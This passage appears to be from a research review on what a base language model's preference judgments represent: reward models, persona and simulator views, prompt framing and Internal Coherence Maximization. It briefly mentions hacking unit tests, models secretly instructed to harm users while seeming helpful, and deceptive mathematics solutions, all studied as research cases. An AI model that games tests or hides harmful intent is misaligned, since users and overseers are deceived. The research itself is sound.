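A second experiment did start from a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Reinforcement learning with the model's endogenous reward raised its average score on five mathematics tests from 33.0 to 38.8. Rewarding a model for producing text to which it already assigns high probability moves it towards the mode, much as lowering the temperature does. Errors can cancel in mathematics because its questions have correct answers, so the improvement fits the denoising account but is little evidence about questions of taste. Li and colleagues warn that the method could amplify biases from the training text.

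### Rewards that depend on exact wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found a weakness in a related kind of reward. An implicit reward model scores an answer by how much more probable it has become since training on preference pairs began:

reward = β × ln(probability after training / probability before training),

where β is a constant. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds from the same language models on the same data.

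In one experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on preferred answers that agreed with a statement and rejected answers that disagreed. Both kinds of model learned to rank these answers perfectly. The researchers then paraphrased the answers without changing their meaning. The explicit models still ranked all of them correctly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

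Their explanation is that training raises the probability of the tokens in a preferred answer, which can lower the probability of other tokens that express the same idea. Holtzman and colleagues had found a similar competition between wordings in GPT-3. With more varied training data, the implicit reward models were again worse on paraphrases and translations, but they matched or outperformed the explicit ones when the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics or code.

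A base model has not been trained on preference pairs, so the 2% figure does not apply directly to its raw likelihood. But raw likelihood also depends on an answer's exact words, which is a reason to doubt that it measures what people think of the content. Razin and colleagues also tested reward models that answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a response is good. These behaved much like explicit reward models, which supports asking for a verdict rather than comparing likelihoods.

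Explicit reward models also depend on the language model they start from. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several starting points on the same preference data, then scored how well they separated good answers from bad ones. The best one built on the base model Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9, compared with 72.8 for the best one built on Meta's post-trained version. When Malik and colleagues used reward models to train an assistant, performance dropped sharply if the two had different starting models, even when the reward model had a high score. These results show that a reward model's scores depend on more than the annotators' labels, though they do not measure whether it favours writing from its own model family.

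### Whether judges prefer predictable text

A model asked for a verdict could still favour whichever text it assigns a higher probability. Some evidence from models used as assistants supports this. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human and model-written descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. Each model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, whereas human judges chose them 36% of the time.

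If likelihood alone explained this, post-trained judges should also favour their own writing over that of other models. Kang and colleagues' results suggest why, since the post-trained model's own replies had far lower perplexity than human ones. Żatuchin found no clear sign of such a preference, with an estimated advantage for a judge's own text of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6).

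Other experiments have found self-preference, but predictability does not fully explain it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measures self-preference as a ratio, where values above 1 mean the judge favours its own outputs. Among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark, though only 1.03 on a health benchmark. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, weakened the bias by replacing a few words with synonyms, but it returned when they removed differences in style more thoroughly.

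The most direct evidence on base models comes from Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* They asked the base and post-trained versions of two 7-billion-parameter model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, which of two short stories was better. Each judge saw 200 pairs written by the other family, in both orders. Nik Khah and Bahreini then estimated how the preference probability changed with the stories' predictability, holding length fixed.

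When predictability was measured with the judge's own base model, OLMo-2's base judge favoured the more predictable story by only about 2.6 percentage points in an average pair, and Zephyr's base judge had essentially no such preference. Ranking by likelihood would have made the choice all but certain for an average OLMo-2 pair, because the two stories differed by 0.45 in log-probability per token, or 90 over 200 tokens. These base models' verdicts were therefore largely independent of the stories' likelihoods.

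Post-training made the models write more predictable stories but barely changed which stories they preferred as judges. No judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point, although the data are consistent with growth of about five points on the pairs that differed most. The study covers only ten story prompts. Each pair also combined stories from different training stages, so a preference for predictable writing is hard to separate from a preference for a particular stage's writing.

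A preference for predictable stories might also be reasonable. In a follow-up, Nik Khah and Bahreini read eight pairs of stories without knowing which story in each pair was more predictable, and judged the more predictable one better in six. Several of the less predictable stories contained contradictions.

The wording of the question made a much larger difference than predictability. As a check, Nik Khah and Bahreini paired stories with scrambled copies. Both base models chose the intact story in at least 88% of pairs, whether the prompt asked which was "better" or "more creative". The post-trained judges also did well when asked which was "better", but all of them failed when asked which was "more creative", and one chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time.

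## The view that the prompt decides who is judging

The wine stain example has so far used fixed author weights, but these weights depend on the context, so they change with the prompt. On this view, a base model has a separate preference probability for every prompt rather than one standing preference between two answers. Whoever writes the prompt largely determines whose preference that probability represents.

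### How a prompt changes the weights

When a researcher adds words to a prompt, an ideal model updates the weight it gives each possible author by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each weight by the probability that the author would have written those words, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Suppose the researcher places the comparison under the heading "Solvents and fabric dyes: a technical review". A chemist might be 11.2 times as likely as a householder to write that heading, and a cleaner 2.3 times as likely.

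| Likely author | Old weight | Relative probability of the heading | New weight | Probability of choosing A | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried householder | 0.40 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Professional cleaner | 0.35 | 2.3 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Chemist | 0.25 | 11.2 | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| All authors | 1.00 | | 1.00 | | 0.25 |

The preference for answer A, the one-line tip, falls from 0.445 to 0.25, even though the model's parameters and the authors' opinions haven't changed. Other headings could produce any value from 0.1, for a heading that only cleaners would write, to 0.9, for one that only householders would write.

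### From agent models to simulators

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated this kind of inference in a toy world. Each article in an invented encyclopedia had one author. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without author labels. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. Setting the network's starting state to the average for one type made it generate that type's statements 89% of the time.

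Most of the network's articles were individually coherent, but they contradicted one another. Andreas concludes that a model trained on people with incompatible beliefs has no belief of its own about the statements they dispute. The same reasoning applies to preferences. If some writers like short tips and others despise them, the training text contains no single preference for the model to learn.

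Andreas also cites an early test on questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. Language models answered about 38% of the questions truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The models are now old, and the professor's prompt also included a stated wish to be truthful, so the name alone may not explain the gain.

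The essay *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous researcher janus, compares a language model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern everything a student does, but we attribute a failed exam to the student. Janus likewise distinguishes the model, or simulator, from the characters it generates, or simulacra. In janus's view, beliefs and goals belong to the characters, and a model that predicts text well can simulate characters with any goals.

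janus also rejects the idea that the prompt picks an author from a fixed cast. Most prompts never occurred in the training text, and their words combine into situations that nobody wrote about. A prompt can describe a chemist with guests arriving in five minutes, and the model will produce a verdict even if no such person ever compared stain removers. The three rows of the table are therefore a simplification, and some simulated judges correspond to no actual writer.

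In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) explain the idea through the game of twenty questions. A model that plays the answerer does not fix an object at the start. If the guesser gives up and asks for the object, then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a model similarly maintains a distribution over the characters compatible with the text so far, rather than fixing one. They also argue that the base model behind these characters has no "true authentic voice" and no preferences of its own.

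The preference probability averages over all the characters compatible with the prompt. If the model writes reasons before its verdict, they become part of the context and narrow the range of characters. After a sentence such as "the tip ignores the type of dye", the author is less likely to be a householder. A developer who samples one set of reasons for each pair may therefore record the verdict of only one kind of author.

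### The persona selection model

Beckmann and Butlin (2026) recount in *Where is the Mind?* that these early accounts treated characters as fleeting products of role-play, while newer work gives one lasting character a central place. The main statement of the newer view is *The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026). They claim that pretraining teaches a base model to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. They think post-training then selects and refines a single persona, the Assistant, whose traits explain much of what the finished product does.

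Someone can therefore speak of the Assistant's preferences without implying that the base model has any. Marks and colleagues report an experiment that distinguishes the Assistant's preferences from the base model's. The prompt is a message from a user who will flip a coin to decide which of two tasks to assign. In one version, heads means a dice problem and tails means a plan to poison a city's water. The message breaks off after "it came up". Claude Sonnet 4.5, a post-trained model, continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

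The base model evidently lacked the Assistant's preferences, or at least they did not affect its prediction. But 50% is also the right forecast for a fair coin, whoever is writing, so the result doesn't show that the base model would be neutral if the prompt asked which task was better. Marks and colleagues also set aside the possibility that a base model has goals of its own, without testing it.

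Other evidence suggests that the Assistant is built from material already in the base model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracts directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. It found that they form early in pretraining and still change the model's behaviour after post-training. Marks and colleagues cite similar work on an "Assistant Axis", a direction that marks how assistant-like a character is. This direction also exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans.

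### Choosing a judge by writing a prompt

A developer who wants labels for the stain answers could present the answers as replies in a household tips forum. If the forum prompt moved the weights to 0.70 for householders, 0.20 for cleaners and 0.10 for chemists, the preference for A would be 0.67, compared with 0.25 for the technical review prompt. A developer who stored hard labels would then record A as the winner with the forum prompt and B with the review prompt, even though the model and the two answers were the same.

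A written principle can instead change how each author chooses, and it may leave the author weights unchanged. Suppose the prompt says to choose the answer that someone could follow while the wine is still wet. Householders, cleaners and chemists can all apply that criterion. If householders now choose A with probability 0.98, cleaners with 0.90 and chemists with 0.92, the original weights give a preference for A of 0.94. No reweighting of their unprompted tastes could produce a preference that high.

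Some principles describe a person, like the wise and friendly one in Constitutional AI. Few documents contain verdicts by people everyone agrees are wise, but many contain a novelist's or an advice columnist's idea of what a wise person would say. janus points out that a fictional character has an implied author with separate intentions. So a verdict given in the wise person's name may reflect writers' ideas of wisdom. Bai and colleagues varied the principle between comparisons, so their reward model learned from a mix of judges they had described themselves.

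Writing the prompt is much like choosing which annotators to hire, but the developer knows less about the result. Annotators can answer questions about their background, whereas nobody can simply look up how much weight a base model gives each possible author. Unplanned details in the prompt, such as spelling, layout or the name of a website, also give the model evidence about the author.

On this view, the two answers being compared also affect who is judging, because they are part of the prompt. A pair of technical answers could give chemists' preferences more weight than a pair of chatty ones would. The model might then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because each comparison would reflect a different mixture of judges. A reward model that gives every answer a single score cannot represent such a cycle.

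### Experiments that change only the framing

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of framing in base models. Each prompt contained four worked examples, a short statement about a person, a situation and a choice between A and B. The researchers changed only the statement, for example from high to low risk tolerance, and measured the change in log odds, the logarithm of p(A)/p(B). They did this for 57 attributes in seven base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The choices concerned opinions, decisions and social situations, so the experiment did not test how framing affects a comparison of two written answers.

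Statements had much less effect when the prompt already described the person at length. When Zhou and colleagues changed one trait inside a full profile, the base models' choices moved only 2% to 10% as much as when the trait stood alone. In the stain example, the technical heading lowered the log odds of A by 0.88. An effect 2% to 10% as large would lower the preference only from 0.445 to between 0.441 and 0.423.

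This need not count against the view, because a long profile already narrows the range of authors, so one more fact should add little. But Zhou and colleagues could not rule out that the trait lost influence merely because the prompt was longer or because of where they inserted the trait. Effects this small are also sensitive to rounding in the computation.

Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, measured the probability a base model assigned to the same answers under different short descriptions of the assistant supposed to have written them. The answers came from post-trained models with hidden instructions, such as to secretly want to harm the user but act helpfully. Amram filtered out any openly suspicious answers before measuring the probabilities.

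The model with the harmful instruction gave a bland reply about a lazy group member. The base model assigned that reply about twice the probability when the prompt described a secretly harmful assistant as when it described one that secretly wanted friendship. A single reply is weak evidence, but with 30 replies combined, the base model's probabilities ranked a set from the secretly harmful model above a set from an uninstructed one 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a similar test with assistants that loved owls or trains, rewording the descriptions made little difference. A sentence about the author can therefore shift a base model's predictions in the right direction, and the sentence's meaning seems to matter more than its exact words. Amram's main experiments used 7-billion-parameter models and measured the probability of answers, not of verdicts.

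*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides some evidence against this view. Its researchers changed a judge's instruction from "You love X" to "You hate X" for twelve animals and scored the same texts again. The preferences they measured for each animal correlated at 0.86 between the two instructions on one set of texts and 0.75 on another. If the described attitude determined the judgment, the results should have differed more. Perhaps the animal's name affected the judgment more than the attitude did, or perhaps people who love owls and people who hate them have much in common as writers. The finding may not apply to base models, because instructions that address the judge as "you" suit post-trained models better.

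### Authors that a prompt fails to specify

Even when framing changes the verdict, the model may not judge as the intended person would. Kang and colleagues note that a few demographic facts describe a vast number of people. If a prompt specifies only a 60-year-old woman from Ohio, the model may continue as a retired nurse in one run and a farmer in the next. They do not consider this an error, because both people fit the description. Their remedy is to supply a long life story or samples of a particular person's dialogue. For a judge, the natural equivalent would be a record of the judge's earlier verdicts.

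More detail in the prompt won't help if the model has learned little about the people described, or has learned mostly what others write about them. Using American survey data, Zhou and colleagues tested whether models could identify which of two groups was more likely to give a certain answer. The base models were right 54% to 70% of the time, while two halves of the human respondents agreed with each other 95% of the time. Naming a group in the prompt can therefore change a model's judgment without making it match the group's. Models may also fail to reproduce how a group's answers to different questions relate to one another.

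Defenders of the view can reply that poor imitation does not give the model a preference that holds across prompts, since its judgment still depends on the prompt. That reply is fair, but poor imitation still weakens the claim that the prompt's writer chooses the judge, because a developer who asks for a rural pensioner may get an outsider's caricature of one.

### The default author

A prompt with almost no information about its author still yields a preference probability. If the model falls back on the proportions in its training text, the result is the broad mixture described in the earlier sections. That mixture is a kind of default, though it doesn't belong to any single character.

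The default judge may be narrower in AI feedback, where post-trained models have usually written both answers. Amram had to leave the description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant out of a comparison of six hidden instructions, because the base model gave any post-trained model's text the highest probability under that description. Such answers therefore look to a base model like an AI assistant's work, and a document that compares two of them probably looks like an evaluation of chatbots, whose likely author is a paid annotator, an AI researcher or another chatbot. This last step is a conjecture, since Amram did not test verdicts, but it gives developers a reason to specify the judge instead of assuming that a plain prompt is neutral.

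Some preferences should hold whichever author the model simulates. Householders, cleaners and chemists would all prefer an answer that removes a stain to one that sets it permanently, and a prompt that changes the weight given to each of them cannot reverse a preference they all share. Nik Khah and Bahreini's base models, for example, preferred intact stories to scrambled ones under either wording of the question. The prompt decides the verdict only where plausible authors disagree. A researcher can check for disagreement by presenting the same comparison as a forum thread, an expert review and a written principle. If the preference stays near 0.9 in all three, the choice of simulated judge matters little, but if it varies between 0.67 and 0.25, the label is hard to interpret without the prompt that produced it.

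## The view that it is evidence about a shared standard

Everyone who writes about stain removers applies the same basic standard, that the stain should come out, though some apply it more competently than others. If a base model has learned this standard from their writing, a researcher can treat the model's judgment as evidence of which answer is better, rather than as the preference of any one group of writers.

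The two readings treat disagreement differently. Suppose 60 of 100 witnesses to a crash report that the traffic light was red. Counted as votes, the reports show a 60:40 split, but as evidence they bear on a question with a single answer. If the witnesses made their mistakes independently, the light was almost certainly red. If all 60 stood behind the same lorry, their reports are little better evidence than one report. On this view, a preference probability of 0.6 for answer A is evidence that A is better, and the strength of that evidence depends on how writers come to make mistakes.

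Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) rely on the same premise in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They argue that pretraining already teaches a model human concepts such as truthfulness and helpfulness, so developers only need to draw them out. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), does this without human labels.

### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

A researcher starts with unlabelled claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and looks for the set of True and False labels that fits together best according to the base model.

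The main part of the score is mutual predictability. The researcher hides one label, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records the log-probability of the hidden label. Repeating this for every claim and adding up the results gives

M = Σ log p(label i | claim i, all the other labelled claims).

Labels that follow a single concept score well, because the model can infer each one from the rest. Unfortunately, so do labels that are all True. The full score therefore subtracts the number of contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true:

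score = α × M − contradictions,

where α is a constant, initially 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims. One is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and another is the reverse. The other two compare writing correct code with hacking unit tests, which means tricking the checks that code is supposed to pass. Ruling out contradictions leaves four possible labellings. With invented probabilities, their scores might be:

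| Labelled more harmless | Probability of each label given the others | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code | 0.9 | −0.42 |
| Lying and hacking tests | 0.7 | −1.43 |
| Honesty and hacking tests | 0.4 | −3.67 |
| Lying and correct code | 0.4 | −3.67 |

The labelling that favours lying and hacking is also fairly coherent, because it consistently reverses the meaning of "harmless". It is not selected because the model has learned what "harmless" means, so the selection depends on more than coherence.

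A real dataset has too many possible labellings to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Label eight random claims at random and resolve any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, or return to an earlier one, and give it the label that is most probable given the current labels.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and keep the pair with the highest score.
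4. Accept the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by d, accept it with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks from 10 towards 0.01, so that the search tolerates fewer setbacks as it goes on.

The finished labels can then serve as examples in a prompt or as training data.

### Results on facts and on helpfulness

Wen and colleagues tested ICM with Llama 3 base models on four tasks. In TruthfulQA, the model judges whether answers to questions that invite misconceptions are true. In GSM8K, it judges whether solutions to school mathematics problems are correct. In the gender task, it judges which of two blog posts a man wrote, and in Alpaca, which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly with each source of labels.

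| Task | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 81.9 | 92.0 (correct answers) |
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 75.1 | 78.1 (correct answers) |
| Gender | 79.7 | 77.0 | 80.5 (correct answers) |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.2 | 65.5 (human annotators) |

The gender task gives the clearest support for reading judgments as evidence. The model guessed the bloggers' gender correctly 80% of the time, while five hired annotators were right only about 60% of the time. A model that reproduced such people's verdicts could not have done that well. It had picked up differences in how the bloggers wrote that few readers notice.

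Alpaca is closer to the judgments that developers use as AI feedback, but it is harder to interpret. The human training labels came from one annotator per pair, while the test's answer key was the majority verdict of four annotators. Training on the ICM labels led to better agreement with the majority than training on individual people's labels did. A shared standard of helpfulness that annotators applied with errors would explain this result, but a model that had learned the majority's taste would get the same result, because the answer key is a vote.

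Wen and colleagues also had the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs, using a version of ICM adapted to longer texts. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant. When scored by Anthropic's reward model for Claude 4 Opus, this assistant did about as well on average as one trained with high-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were better.

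Later work suggests that the search adds less than these results imply. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found that a single example with a random label brought Llama's accuracy on Alpaca within one percentage point of its accuracy with correctly labelled examples. The example apparently showed the model what kind of question it was answering, and the model already had a usable concept of helpfulness. This supports the premise that pretraining teaches the concept, but it also suggests that much of the Alpaca result came from the prompt.

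Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, its label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 claims. They pointed out that the contradiction check for TruthfulQA used the correct answers to decide which claims had to share a label, which may have inflated the score of 90.9%. One of Wen's coauthors had earlier replicated the main findings with separate code and a different base model.

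### When another concept is more prominent

ICM can find only concepts that are salient, meaning prominent in the model's existing understanding of the task. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The prompt asked which of two poems was better, without mentioning this taste, and ICM did no better than guessing. On the evidence view, this failure is reassuring, because one person's preference for sun poems isn't part of a shared standard of poetry.

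A search that finds the wrong shared concept is more worrying. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) examines an earlier method, which looks for a pattern in a network's internal activity that gives confident and opposite answers to a statement and its negation. The paper proves that every yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy this requirement perfectly. For example, one could label "yes" true if a question has an even number of words and "no" true otherwise, and the labels would never contradict each other.

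Mutual predictability helps exclude arbitrary rules like this one, because a model is unlikely to infer them from examples. It gives less protection against a rival concept that the model understands well. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, each film review came with a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The unsupervised methods learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

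Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found a more realistic case in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used statements rated by the fact-checking website PolitiFact, labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, almost every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. They did not test ICM, but one of their methods resembles it because it repeatedly uses a base model's own labels as examples for the next round. A researcher without an answer key could have mistaken these orderly labels for judgments of truth.

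### Coherence as regularisation

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why coherent answers might nevertheless be right. They treat coherence as a form of regularisation, which means penalising complicated explanations so that a learner does not mistake noise for a pattern. Here, an explanation is a complete set of answers to all the questions, and its complexity is the number of bits needed to describe it:

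description length = −log₂ p(answer 1) − log₂ p(answer 2 | answer 1) − …

The pretrained model supplies the probability of each answer given the earlier ones, so it acts as the prior, the starting estimate of which answers go together. The most coherent set of answers is the one with the shortest description, which is also the one with the highest joint probability. ICM uses a closely related score, based on how well the model predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

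If a researcher knows the right answers to 1,000 randomly chosen questions, one of the theorems limits how far a set of answers' accuracy on those questions can differ from its accuracy on all of them. With 95% probability, the difference is at most 32 percentage points for a set that takes 100 bits to describe, and at most 15 points for one that takes 20 bits. Another theorem shows that the best guaranteed accuracy comes from the prior closest to the process that generates the right answers. Qiu and colleagues take that prior to be a pretrained model in practice.

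This guarantee requires some known answers, and ICM has none. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the pretraining text can take their place, because the prior already reflects that text, but they have not proved this. The guarantee also concerns the worst case, so another form of regularisation could do better on ordinary problems. Finally, the true set of answers must be more coherent under the model than an average set, or the search may settle on a set that is coherent but false.

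Some evidence suggests that this last condition holds in mathematics. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest solutions to difficult problems and also wrong but convincing ones. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it judged each solution individually. But across groups of about five related problems, the honest solutions made one another easier to predict than the deceptive ones did, and a score based on this difference distinguished the two kinds.

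Their example about sauces shows that when there is no truth to find, the most coherent pair of answers can differ from the most popular answer to each question. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% are split evenly among four combinations, with mustard or some other sauce on burgers and ketchup or some other sauce on fries. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair, with a joint probability of 0.30 compared with 0.175 for each alternative. Yet more people choose mustard for burgers and ketchup for fries, at 35% each, than choose mayonnaise for either.

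The theory defines accuracy as the chance of matching an answer from the process that generates answers. If that process is this group of diners, the most coherent pair is right 30% of the time, while mustard and ketchup are right 35%. Mayonnaise scores highest on coherence because the minority who like it all agree with one another.

### Two coherent moral outlooks

The same problem arises with moral questions. Suppose 20 people ask whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth, and each question comes with two answers, one recommending a comforting lie and the other recommending honesty. Of the people who write about such questions, 60% put kindness first and 40% put honesty first. Each follows their own outlook 90% of the time. An ideal model of these writers would score three possible labellings as follows, using natural logarithms:

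| Answers labelled better | Mutual predictability | Joint log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| The comforting lie in all 20 | −2.1 | −2.6 |
| Honesty in all 20 | −2.1 | −3.0 |
| The comforting lie in 12, honesty in 8 | −19.7 | −20.2 |

The labelling that reproduces the writers' 60:40 split does by far the worst, because few individual writers would produce it. Searching for coherence therefore removes the disagreement that the mixture of writers preserves.

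ICM gives the two consistent outlooks the same score. Once 19 labels favour honesty, they almost certainly express the honesty-first outlook, so the twentieth has a 0.9 probability of favouring honesty too, however rare that outlook is. The scores would still tie if only 5% of writers put honesty first. Joint probability, by contrast, depends on the 60:40 split, so it is 1.5 times as high for kindness.

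ICM's random start would then largely determine which outlook it returns. If at least five of the eight starting labels favour honesty, which happens 36% of the time, the labels that follow will tend to favour honesty too. Questions of fact seem less sensitive to the start. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues began the search with eight wrong labels. One concept probably dominated there, so later labels could correct the early ones.

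Real moral outlooks are unlikely to be exactly balanced, but the one that prevails need not be the more common one. Qiu and colleagues repeatedly regenerated Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions, each time showing it its other answers. The scientific answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues say they picked the clearest of three set-ups. The experiment also concerned style in a post-trained model, so it only suggests what might happen to moral judgments in a base model.

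A defender of the evidence view can reply that moral outlooks are rarely coherent for long. Qiu and colleagues note that defences of slavery came into conflict with the idea of universal human rights, and they see coherence as a way to expose such conflicts. This resembles reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their principles and their judgments of particular cases until the two agree. A larger and more varied set of questions might therefore rule out one of the outlooks in the example. But Qiu and colleagues leave open whether only one would remain, and two thoughtful people can reach different equilibria.

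### Checkable answers and matters of taste

Coherence is better evidence of truth when a question has a checkable answer. True statements tend to support one another because they describe the same world, whereas mistakes, except for shared misconceptions, usually have many unrelated causes. In matters of taste, different outlooks can each be coherent, and there is no common fact by which to choose between them.

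Many moral questions fall in between. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to four base models. On a set of everyday moral judgments, its labels matched the answer key at least 81% of the time. On the ETHICS benchmark, they matched 86% to 96% of the time for common-sense morality, but in some models only 60% for utilitarian questions about which experience is more pleasant. One of these questions compares an afternoon of hide-and-seek in which a little brother giggles throughout with one in which he gets tired enough to nap without whining. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the difficulty of weighing consequences, but the answer to a question like this may also depend on whose pleasure counts.

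ETHICS uses judgments from annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain, and excludes items on which too few of them agreed. High accuracy therefore shows that base models can recover a moral consensus where one exists. It provides little evidence about contested questions, since the benchmark leaves most of them out.

The model's confidence may not show whether it is judging a matter of fact or a matter of values. When Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value statements, every method that had no answer key for these items scored the political statements about as confidently as the mathematics solutions. A preference probability near 1 could therefore reflect either strong evidence about a fact or a strong leaning toward one of several outlooks.

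A researcher can make some matters of taste checkable by naming whose taste is in question. For example, one can check whether hurried householders prefer a one-line tip to a page of instructions, even though neither is better in general. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used ICM to run a separate search for each of 13 countries with the same base model. They gave the resulting labels as examples to a post-trained model, which then predicted the country's most common answers to other survey questions. It was right 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples contained real survey answers. The model did about eight points worse when given equally accurate but less coherent labels, so coherence is informative once the prompt has specified whose standard to apply.

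The same approach worked for choosing between two written answers. For people with preferences such as brief facts or scholarly detail, ICM's examples led to the preferred answer 78.7% of the time, compared with 79.2% for human-labelled examples. However, the model predicted answers from some countries poorly. Predictions for Nigeria improved by more than 30 percentage points, to 70%, after Mahbub and colleagues supplied four real answers to the questions on which the model was least certain. They warn that the pretraining text may misrepresent places with little presence on the internet, and a search for coherence cannot correct an error that is consistent throughout the text.

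## The view that it represents no group of people

The remaining view is that a base model's preference belongs to the model, not to any group of people who write. The preference originates in human writing, but the developer's choice of text, the training process and the form of the question can change it until it matches no group's opinion. One argument for this view is that models trained on broadly similar text have different preferences. Another is that a model can match a group's answers to each question separately and still combine them in ways that no member of the group would.

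### Love and freedom

If base models reflected what writers prefer, two models trained on much the same writing should reflect much the same preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found a lasting difference between two companies' models. They first used exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as a reply to a question that one word can answer. For "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love". One built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

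To test whether this pattern was general, Christian and colleagues took ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, and wrote 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing in various wordings and half for the worst. Here they scored only words from psychologists' dictionaries. One dictionary lists words for agency, which concerns a person's own goals ("success", "ability"), and for communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "friends").

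The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma ones did, and the Gemma ones ranked communion words higher. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. A model that ranked "freedom" higher only because the word was more probable would have done so in both cases, so the reversal suggests a difference in values. The effect was medium-sized, at about 0.4 standard deviations. It was also relative, since both model families had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens. On average, Llama's top ten included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, compared with five and none for Gemma.

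Christian and colleagues then looked for the same difference in the underlying language models. They measured the log-probabilities of 82 nouns in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and found the same pattern, including the reversal, in both the post-trained and pretrained versions. The pretrained result is the most direct evidence about base models, though it comes from two small models.

To compare more models, they treated the difference between two models as a reward in its own right. If the first model gives a word probability p and the second gives it q, the word's score is

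½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p).

A positive score means that the second model gives the word a higher probability. If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.6, the score is 0.35 × 1.79, or about 0.63. The first factor keeps meaningless tokens from dominating the ranking. Such a token might have a probability of one in a trillion in Gemma and one in a billion in Llama. Its log ratio would be 6.9, but its score would be only a few billionths.

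With the post-trained versions of the same two small models, "Freedom" scored highest of 85,517 tokens. "Love" scored second lowest, above only the asterisks that mark bold text, so the measure reflects formatting habits as well as values. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of post-trained Llama and Gemma models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

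With enough labels, a reward model should reflect its annotators' preferences instead of the ones it started with. Christian and colleagues tested this by training reward models from small post-trained models, with identical settings and data. They also examined a pair of reward models that other developers had trained on much more data.

| Preference pairs | Starting models | Gap between agency and communion |
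|---|---|---|
| 13,000 to 53,000 | Llama and Gemma | Remained, but shrank with more data |
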